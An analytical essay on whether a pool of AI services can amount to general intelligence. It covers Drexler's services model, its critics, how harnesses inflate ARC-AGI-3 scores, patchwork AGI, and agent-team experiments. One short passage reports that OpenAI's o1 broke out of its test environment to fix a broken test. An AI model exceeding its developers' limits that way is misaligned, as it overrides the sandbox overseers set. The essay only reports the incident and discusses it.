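Drexler writes that an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities brings with it the ability to perform new tasks. That is true only if the development works. Suppose one company's pool of AI services received 200 unfamiliar requests last year and built a satisfactory service for 180 of them. That record is good evidence that the pool can extend itself, at least to similar requests. A company with no record and a program called Universal Service Builder has no such evidence, because the program's name doesn't show that it works.

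A pool of services that is good at building new ones can also fail because it has no data to train a new service on, or no way to check its answers. A pool that can build any service for which somebody supplies a million labelled examples is much less general than one that can find or produce its own examples. In 2019, Drexler expected AI development to depend on human insight for some time, for instance in deciding which range of designs an automated search should cover. If a pool still needs this help, its new abilities are partly due to the people who provide it.

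In the extreme case, a pool containing only an excellent service builder might count as a general intelligence on its first day, before it could answer a question about physics or translate a sentence. This isn't absurd, since a clever child is in much the same position. But nobody would ask the child to design a spacecraft within a week. Knowing that a system can learn to do almost anything is of little use to a customer who doesn't also know how long the learning takes.

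### How long a customer can wait

Drexler sets no limit on the delay. Without one, a program that tried every possible design until one worked might count as generally intelligent, even if it took billions of years. But some delay must be allowed for people to qualify, because they take years to learn engineering.

Drexler's phrase "any behavioral definition" is too strong, because behavioural definitions differ on how much a delay matters. Suppose the pool needs three days to build its Hungarian translator. During that time, it would fail a five-minute Turing test in Hungarian. In Legg and Hutter's framework, it would lose any reward that was available only during those three days. Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, the delay might hardly matter, because much paid work can wait three days.

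Averaging response times can also hide the delay. Suppose the finished translator takes one minute to answer. If 1,000 customers ask for Hungarian one after another, the first waits three days and the rest wait a minute each, so the average is just over five minutes. If they ask for 1,000 different services that each take three days to build, every customer waits at least three days. A pool that receives mostly popular requests will therefore look much faster than one that receives mostly new ones, although new requests are the better test of generality.

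It would be reasonable to compare the delay with the time a capable person needs to learn the same task, and to report what share of tasks the pool can take on within an hour, a week and a year. A pool that takes three days to learn Hungarian learns it much faster than a person could, but a crew whose heat shield is failing needs a pool that can already deal with the problem. Drexler describes the services as "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning they come ever closer to covering every task but may never cover them all. A real pool would always have some gaps, so its generality would be a matter of degree.

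### Description, prediction and advice

In his slides, Drexler called the services model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It also contains predictions, and the three kinds of claim need different evidence.

In Drexler's model, increasingly automated research and development produces AI, which people use for particular tasks such as translating or steering cars. This description fitted most AI products in 2019. Drexler had also envisioned a specialised system behind each service, but in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* he acknowledged that language models had turned out differently, since one model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He pointed out that developers still adapt these models to particular roles. His description of how people use AI was therefore more accurate than his expectations about what they would build.

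Drexler also predicts that services will spread until they cover nearly every task, and that this will happen, or easily could, before anyone builds a superintelligent general agent. This prediction could be wrong even if the description is right, because the automation of research might stall or a general agent might arrive while the pool of services still had large gaps. He never ruled out such agents, and wrote in 2019 that they would probably come unless somebody actively prevented it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he suggested that language models might offer a more direct route to them than people had supposed.

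Drexler advises developers to keep to the services model because he thinks it is safer. This advice could be good even if his prediction that services will spread is wrong, and companies about to build general agents might need it most. The advice could also be bad even if the prediction is right, because services could turn out to be dangerous.

A reader can therefore take the model seriously while doubting much of it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions.

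The claim that a suitable set of services would be a general intelligence doesn't depend on the description, the prediction or the advice. It could be true even if nobody ever built such a set. If companies prefer to build large general models, that is evidence against Drexler's prediction but not against this claim. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find something that a single system could do or learn, but that no set of services, however well coordinated, could do or learn in a reasonable time.

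## The case for one general system over many services

Few of Drexler's critics try to refute the claim in that way. Most grant that a good enough set of services would be generally intelligent, but doubt that anyone will end up relying on one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, argued this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He thought weak services would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent, and services powerful enough to compete would be hard to make safe.

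Ngo agreed with Drexler about the early stages, expecting services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. But imitation might not take services beyond this level. In a later exchange about his post, Ngo described a future in which services spread through every industry but never become able to do fundamental research, and general agents eventually overtake them.

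He also argued that the only general intelligence we know, our own, belongs to individuals who pursue open-ended goals and learn by interacting with the world. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, thought the history of technology was a better precedent. Ngo replied that no earlier technology could do everything that humans do, so we can't infer from that history what such a technology would look like. Neither precedent settles much. Evolution favoured organisms that reproduced, whereas companies favour programs that make money, and the results may be very different.

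### Plans that are hard to split

Ngo gave writing his own post as an example of a task that doesn't divide neatly. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading. He had to keep that impression in mind most of the time, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

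Running a company raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a company that builds cargo spacecraft decides to carry tourists. Tourists need a gentler descent, which requires a different heat shield. That changes the craft's weight, the fuel it needs, the ticket price and the number of customers. If separate programs make these decisions, each could choose sensibly and the company could still end up with a craft that nobody can afford to fly in.

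How bad this is depends on how many parts of the plan affect one another. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs to keep consistent if every part can affect every other, but only 30 if each part is linked to three others. Drexler, who thinks that many subjects have little to do with one another, expects the links to be sparse. He argued, in emails that Shah published with his permission, that the limits of human minds don't explain this sparseness, while Shah suspected that they do. To help decide who is right, researchers could connect the internal layers of two networks, train them on apparently unrelated tasks, and measure how strong the connections become.

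Several programs can share closely linked decisions if they can follow the same plan. Shah imagined one service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that reads the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Each does only a short job at a time, but together they could complete a long project. Drexler makes a similar point in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Human institutions divide large projects among people who propose plans, choose between them, carry out the pieces and check the results. This lets them send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody involved understands everything.

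The comparison between a space agency and a pool of AI services is limited because everyone who works at the agency is generally intelligent. An engineer whose only job is to reduce weight can still notice that a lighter seat would injure a passenger and say so, while a program that knows only about weight can't. The Moon landings show that generally intelligent people can divide up a plan, but not how much general ability each service would need.

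### The program that shares out the work

The orchestrator is the part most likely to need general ability. Ngo argued that combining specialised modules to perform new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. The router in the earlier toy example could choose between a coin specialist and a maze specialist without being able to play either game, but it only had to sort tasks into two kinds. Dividing up an unfamiliar task is harder, because the orchestrator first has to work out what the parts are.

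Suppose a customer wants her 80-year-old father to fly on one of the company's spacecraft. A good orchestrator queries a medical program for how much acceleration he can stand, and passes the limit to the program that plans the descent. The orchestrator doesn't need to have the limit already, but it does need the information that a passenger's age matters to a descent. Without that, it may never query the medical program, even if that program could supply the limit.

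The orchestrator therefore needs breadth, though it can leave most of the depth to specialists. Its breadth is necessary for the pool's general intelligence but not sufficient, because an orchestrator that knows which questions to ask still can't design a spacecraft without good answers. A critic would therefore go too far in concluding that any pool able to handle open-ended requests has a general system at its centre and that the other programs are merely its tools.

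Ngo guessed that Drexler would break up the orchestrator too. One service could list the considerations relevant to a request, another could look for omissions and a third could assign the work. We would then have to ask whether this group could do the orchestrator's job as well as a single model, which is the same problem of splitting tasks, now applied to the orchestrator itself.

Drexler has since moved some way towards his critics. In 2023 he expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. His June 2025 article *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes systems in which some models direct specialised agents, and he writes that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". He still uses the language of specialisation, but he includes a generalist among the services.

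### Keeping people in the loop

People could coordinate the work themselves and use AI only for information and advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that this arrangement wouldn't last. He was criticizing a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for AI that works like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern pointed out that users want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that.

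Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. Human approval can introduce errors too. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

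Gwern also thought that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat may learn to call everything a dog, but one that can choose its training data can select more images of cats. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level at Go by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain. Gwern added that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

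These arguments are strong against systems that only give advice but much weaker against Drexler's model, because his services can act. One service can steer a car, and another can choose the data used to train a third. Shah pointed out in reply to Gwern that a pool of services that improve one another doesn't need a self-improving agent. Gwern argues for autonomy, which a group of programs can also have.

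Ngo argued that once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, a company has no reason to keep her. He predicted that the narrow AIs would then merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them. Shah thought people would keep control of important decisions for longer, much as a driver follows a navigation app but checks that it isn't sending her down a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the people would be more like a board of directors.

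Ngo is probably right about who would be in charge, but a company can replace its chief executive without merging its departments. Human chief executives already make decisions for whole companies whose departments remain separate. To show that the departments would merge too, Ngo needs a reason why one system would do their work better or more cheaply.

### Learning once for every task

Ngo reasoned that people use mostly the same faculties for most of what they do. If the physics, conversation and spacecraft programs all need to read and reason, training them separately means training the same abilities three times, while a single system could learn them once. If it could also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody would have to keep retraining it.

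Foundation models made this argument much stronger. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early foundation model. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett objected that the report had neglected foundation models. The report had left him picturing an economy that trains a new model from scratch for every task. That might make sense when training takes little compute, but it is extremely wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

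Barnett illustrated the waste with invented figures. Suppose automating each task with its own model costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

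The two methods cost the same for one task, but the second task is a thousand times cheaper with the general model. Companies using separate models would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others slowly, whereas with a general model they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett acknowledged that real models become general gradually, so the change may be less sudden than in his example.

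A general model may also do better work. Shah argued that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, one model that learns a whole task will outperform a system built from separate parts, at least on the kinds of example it trained on. He cited computer vision and language processing, where this had already happened. With fewer resources, the system of parts usually performs better, and harder tasks require more resources before the single model overtakes it. Shah therefore expected systems of parts to perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage at any given time, and single models to take over those tasks later. He accepted that a system of parts should cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

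Ngo objected to modules only if people had to specify, or even understand, what each one does. He thought such modules would perform badly because people don't know enough about how the best cognitive structures work. In his view, developers would get better results by letting the modules and their connections emerge in training.

Drexler replied to Shah that any mechanism that combines knowledge inside one model should also work between services. Services can exchange vectors instead of sentences, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. A language service could supply a translator, a spelling corrector and a text classifier, and learn from the errors of all three. This would recover much of the transfer between tasks that is lost when services are separate. But the more closely services train together, the harder it becomes to say what each one does, and the less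 the whole system differs from one large network.

### One model in several roles

Barnett's figures favour general models, but a general model isn't necessarily a general agent. A company can use one model in many narrow roles. Drexler relied on this distinction in his own 2023 reassessment. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unitary system would be more complex than a set of services. But he thought general models made specialisation easier, because developers can adapt them with further training or just instructions. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable, and listed inertia and bragging rights among the bad reasons for building them.

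Suppose the company from the opening example replaces its four programs with four copies of one model, each with its own instructions, tools and records. A customer might notice no difference, and on Drexler's definition the copies still provide four services. The company can still keep a customer's private conversation away from the spacecraft copy, ask one copy to criticise another's design, and release a new version of the model without letting any copy modify itself.

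However, the pool's breadth no longer comes from combining its members. The original physics program couldn't hold a conversation, but the physics copy in the new pool could if someone changed its instructions. An engineer could test how much the combination contributes by giving one copy all the tools and records and setting it the tasks one after another. If it did as well as the four copies together, the pool would still be generally intelligent, but it would be a poor example of a group having general intelligence that its members lack.

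Adding a service also becomes a different kind of work. If the model can already work in Hungarian, creating a Hungarian translator takes a sentence of instructions instead of three days of development. If a task is beyond the model, the company needs a better model, and it probably can't train one itself. Barnett expected only a few firms to be able to afford the leading models, and thought that a firm using a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have effectively no market share. The model's supplier would then control much of the ability to extend the pool. The copies would also tend to share the model's faults.

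Specialised models could remain in use because they are cheaper to run. Barnett expected companies to adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as much as they could without hurting its performance on that task. A small model might be enough for acceptable translation, while an AI chief executive would benefit from the broadest model available. Drexler went further and expected the best general applications to use several models even for language-only tasks.

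### The 2019 prediction in 2026

Drexler has acknowledged that language models didn't fit his expectation of a specialised system behind each service. Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth on this point, and developers now usually start with a general model when they build a set of services.

It is harder to say whether AI has become one system or many. Barnett credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought that AI was already moving towards one huge system, and pointed out that ChatGPT was more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected. Barnett and the commenter were partly counting different things. A company may train one model and run a million copies of it, each serving a different customer. The copies have the same abilities, but they don't act as a unit unless they share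 information or work towards a common result.

Drexler thinks events have supported his view on this point. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that multi-component systems have become dominant and that orchestration has become central. He calls the state of the art "a pool of resources, not a creature". But he is judging his own prediction, and the article he cites on multi-component systems, from Berkeley AI Research, dates from February 2024. A system with several components may also get nearly all its ability from one of them.

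GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a hard task for a general model, varied widely with the software around the model. This is consistent with Shah's account of structured systems and gives some independent support to the view that a system is more than its model. But better software around one model is different from a team of specialists, so these scores don't show that specialists would have helped.

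Some researchers still favour specialisation. Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argued for it in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their title is a recommendation, though, whereas Drexler predicted what companies would find it worthwhile to build.

Gwern's prediction that users would want agents has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Drexler answers that today's "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. The o1 case fits both descriptions, since the model went beyond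 the limits its developers set, but did so to complete the task they gave it.

Long assignments are equally ambiguous evidence. A model that works alone on a program for a day has to keep its plan consistent across thousands of small decisions, and Ngo doubted that a set of narrow services could do this. But if the model stops when the program is finished, it is also a service, because it has delivered a bounded result to a client. Such products show that one model can keep a long plan consistent, but not that it does so better than several models with a good orchestrator.

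A fairer comparison would give both arrangements the same budget and the same unfamiliar tasks, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If Shah is right, each new single model will handle more of the tasks that once needed a team, while teams move on to harder ones. If Drexler is right that links between subjects are sparse, the team should still do better on some broad tasks, however good the single model becomes.

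## Which parts count as the system being tested

Before comparing one model with a team of services, a tester has to decide which parts belong to each. A model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that sends it successive requests, manages its memory and may give it tools. The tester can treat the harness as part of the system or as something the system uses, and this choice of system boundary can change the verdict. For example, a woman with a calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers in seconds, but this is poor evidence that she could do it without one.

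### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a good case study because its organisers ran the same model with two harnesses. The test consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones, so the player has to experiment. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two finished it.

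The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. The designers cap the credit for beating the baseline, and they don't count thinking as an action.

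Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. Suppose an AI matches the human on the first three levels and takes twice as many actions on the last two. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 55 per cent, even though it finished the game. The later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets a rule and must rediscover it wastes actions on the levels that count most.

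### What each harness keeps

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. Both runs used games that ARC Prize keeps from the public.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between requests, it keeps any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web.

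ARC Prize ran both tests, and only the memory features are OpenAI's, although TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the adapter OpenAI's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as it was in July, when it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness doesn't mention dropping old messages, so OpenAI's article may not describe the harness used to test Astra.

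ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different settings. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. The gain of about 61 points in the top row is harder to explain. If "none" means the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain must have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize didn't report results for each feature separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

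Changing which parts count as the system between two measurements can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9 per cent to the model, and many people compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

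The choice of boundary may even determine which model ranks first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from November 2026 of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 needed the adapter for its perfect score. On the Standard harness, according to the same paper, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent. If those figures are right, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, although GPT-6.2 leads in the listed results.

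### Restoring a memory or adding an ability

One reading of Astra's results is that the adapter restores a memory that any mind needs. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI says that when Sol's private reasoning was not kept, it had to work out the game again after every action. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The company has an interest in high scores, but it also uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so it did not invent them for the test.

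Chollet largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings that any developer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost.

On the other reading, the adapter gives the model an ability it lacks. The Standard harness already lets a model remember anything it writes down, and deciding what to write down is part of learning a new game. With this harness, Astra invented its own shorthand for objects, coordinates and planned moves, but it still lost more than a third of the marks. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. TNW says that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while the product on sale is a model. But it also says that any developer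 can use the adapter's features, so OpenAI also sells the means to assemble the system.

The memory reading seems closer to the truth, because the adapter mostly stores the model's own work and can't preserve an insight the model never had. Sol, with the same kind of memory, got 38.3 per cent, far below Astra's score, although the comparison is rough because the two played different sets of games. The Standard score is still useful for judging how well Astra chooses what to remember. Neither harness reproduces the human test exactly. People took it with continuous memory and no scratch pad, and the Standard harness provides the reverse.

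Some harnesses do supply answers. The test's designers released one that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, much as Block's machine repeats its programmers' replies. A less extreme harness, from Duke University, raised the score of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 on one game from zero to 97.1 per cent, but on another the model scored zero with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that a specially engineered harness may not help with unfamiliar games. In such cases, part of the score measures the insight of the people who wrote the harness.

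Testing "the model alone" doesn't settle which parts count, because companies can change what a model includes. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outsiders applied to existing models, and OpenAI later built it into o1, which it sold as a model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will be built into models too. It also acknowledges that a model may use tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them.

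ARC Prize says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and the games are still closed puzzles even if we count everything in the adapter as part of Astra. Changing which parts count as the system can raise its score without widening the range of tasks the test covers.

### People inside the system

The boundary matters even more when a system can ask people for help. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that arises from a group of agents, though no single agent has it. They allow that the group might include people, but admit that this arguably makes the idea trivial, since AI agents with human help may easily do whatever an AGI could.

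To decide whether a group that includes people counts as patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues ask how much the people do and who is in charge. The AI agents may hire people for narrow, specialised tasks or physical work. If the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, the group counts as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

Suppose AI agents run the spacecraft company. They decide to build a cheaper craft, divide the project into 100 tasks and do 97 of them. They hire engineers to design the heat shield, find out why the engine vibrates and work out how to land in a storm. Each of these tasks is narrow and specialised, and the engineers have no say in the company's objectives. So the company seems to meet the condition, even though the engineers do the hardest parts. Without them, the agents could still negotiate contracts and order parts, but they could not build a craft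 that survives re-entry.

A narrow task can be very hard, and whoever sets the objectives may be unable to achieve them alone. The condition makes more sense as a guide to danger. A group of agents that chooses its own goals and can hire any expert it needs could do a lot of harm, whoever does the thinking. Meeting the condition is much weaker evidence that the agents themselves are intelligent.

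Physical help, unlike cognitive help, does not weaken the agents' claim to general intelligence, because most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks. If the agents design a heat shield and pay someone to bolt it on, the design is still their work.

An evaluator could measure how much of the thinking the staff do by giving the company 50 unfamiliar projects with its engineers, then 50 similar ones with staff who only carry out instructions for physical tasks. If successes fell from 45 to 42, the agents would be supplying nearly all the intelligence. If successes fell to 4, the fully staffed company would still be very capable, but companies were already very capable before they had any AI.

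### Where to draw the line

A tester could include whatever the model can reliably use, whatever its maker deploys with it, whatever one operator controls, or whatever supplies the problem-solving. These rules give different answers for a model that uses a calculator, searches the web or hires an expert:

| Rule | Calculator | Web search | Hired expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably available | In, if the model always has it | Usually out | Out, unless always on call and trusted |
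| Deployed together | In, if built into the product | Search program in, other people's pages out | In only if sold as part of the service |
| Common control | In, if the operator runs it | Search program in if the operator runs it, pages out | Partly in, since the operator sets only the task |
| Supplies the problem-solving | In for arithmetic, minor for design | In if a page contains the solution, minor if only a fact | In if the expert does the hard part |

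The rule about reliable availability comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they proposed the parity principle, which says that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Their example was Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. They thought the internet would usually fail these conditions but another person might meet them.

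Both of Astra's harnesses largely meet this standard. The adapter supplies the model's earlier reasoning with each request, and the notes in the Standard harness are even more like Otto's notebook. The parity principle therefore supports counting either kind of memory as part of the system, but it doesn't determine which kind a tester should provide. It is also too broad for judging intelligence. If a model could phone an expert engineer at any hour and always accepted her answers, the two might count as one system, but the model itself would be no better at engineering.

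Counting everything a company deploys together as the system suits customers, who want to know what the product can do. It would include Astra's retained reasoning, since OpenAI sells that feature. But the result would then depend on how the company packages its product. If a chatbot subscription came to include phone access to the engineer, the system would count as far more intelligent even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

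Grouping programs by who controls them helps decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues' condition on setting objectives is a rule of this kind. When the aim is to measure ability, this grouping can include too much, because one company may control a thousand programs that never communicate, or too little, because programs that work together may belong to different companies.

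The best rule for judging intelligence is to count as part of the system whatever does the problem-solving that the task is meant to test. People already apply this rule when they withdraw their praise from Jones after learning how he played the grandmasters. What counts therefore depends on the task. A model can still deserve credit for designing a heat shield if it looks up a material's melting point, but not if it downloads a finished design.

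This rule is harder to apply than the others. Besides checking whether the score falls when a part is removed, the tester also has to find out what the part contributes and where that contribution came from. Cutting off the electricity would reduce any score to zero, even though electricity doesn't solve the problems. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move. ARC Prize described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools. That is fair when comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote these programs while playing, so the problem-solving in them was its own. If an engineer had written them in advance, she would deserve some of the credit.

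A tester has to apply whichever rule she chooses equally to single models and to pools of services. If she counts Astra's compaction as part of Astra, she can't exclude a pool's orchestrator just because it is a separate program.

Suppose the spacecraft company replaces its three engineers with programs that give the same answers. The company can do everything it could before, so its customers notice no difference. But all of its problem-solving is now artificial, so a generally intelligent company has become an AGI. Its behaviour is evidence of general intelligence before and after the change, but we can tell whether that intelligence is artificial only by looking at who or what does the work.

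## Whether groups of AI agents can do what no member can

In patchwork AGI, general intelligence has to come from the group rather than from one very able member. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents counts as patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and if those tasks cover enough cognitive domains to meet a standard for general intelligence.

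They warn that people might not notice when this happens. Developers can run standard tests on a single AGI, whereas a network might acquire its abilities slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, found both patterns in a mathematical model of agents playing simple games. Depending on the conditions, the agents took up complementary roles one after another or in a sudden cascade without warning. The model shows that both patterns are possible, but not which one real AI agents would follow.

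### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate their idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis, but no single member can.

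Whether this is a new ability depends on why A couldn't write the report alone. B can search and D can run code because somebody gave them those tools. If all four agents are copies of one model, A might do the whole job with the same tools. The case for a new ability would be stronger if D had learnt statistics that A never learnt, or if the filings were too long for A's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Tomašev and colleagues list limits in tools, training and context windows as ones that a group can overcome, but giving A the right software would remove only the first.

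The test doesn't specify whether the lone agent gets the same tools and computing budget as the group. If four agents spend $40 on a report and the lone agent fails with $10, we don't know what it would have done with $40. The test also doesn't specify how many domains are enough. A network that writes financial, legal and medical reports might have shown ability in three domains, or only in report-writing.

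Read strictly, it also leaves out one kind of generality. In the opening example, each program can answer every question in its own subject alone, as the physics program can for physics. If customers never ask questions that span subjects, the pool covers a wider range than any member does, yet some member could solve each of its tasks alone. A good router is enough to cover many separate tasks, but agents must be able to use one another's work to solve a task that none of them can solve alone. Most experiments on teams of agents concern this second ability.

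### Six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, the agents discussed the task. In the third, an orchestrator directed them, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion among the agents. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran 260 combinations of model, team and test. They kept the instructions and tools the same, and set the same limit on total steps for a team as for a single agent.

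These are the average scores for single agents and for teams with an orchestrator:

| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The orchestrated team was far better at one kind of task, about as good at three and worse at two. Teams whose members talked directly did slightly better than single agents at web research (34.7 per cent) and office tasks (66.4 per cent). In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did much worse than one agent.

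Records of the runs help explain the difference. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. In financial analysis, the single agent went through its sources one by one and didn't cover enough of them. The team could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined the findings.

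Teams also tended to help less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of the tasks. The discussing teams' small gain on office tasks is an exception to this tendency. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores.

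The financial result is the best measured support for Tomašev and colleagues' example because the task is nearly the same, but it falls short of their test. The single agents already completed more than a third of the tasks, and the averages don't show whether the teams' extra successes were on tasks a single agent could never do or on tasks it would have done on a second attempt. The budgets also weren't equal in every respect. Kim and colleagues report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as a single agent with matched performance.

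Teams can also fail in ways that a single agent can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 types of failure. Kim and colleagues used this classification and grouped the types into badly specified tasks or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the work. They estimated that coordination failures multiplied a measure of wasted effort by 17.2 when agents worked separately, but by only 4.4 when an orchestrator could catch mistakes. The teams' overall error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

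### Five attempts or five colleagues

A team can do better than one agent even if its members do not cooperate, because several attempts at a problem are often better than one. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and its mistakes are independent. If it answers each question five times and we take the majority answer, its accuracy rises to about 84 per cent. Five such agents that debated each question and scored 80 per cent would look much better than one agent, even though they would have scored higher by simply voting.

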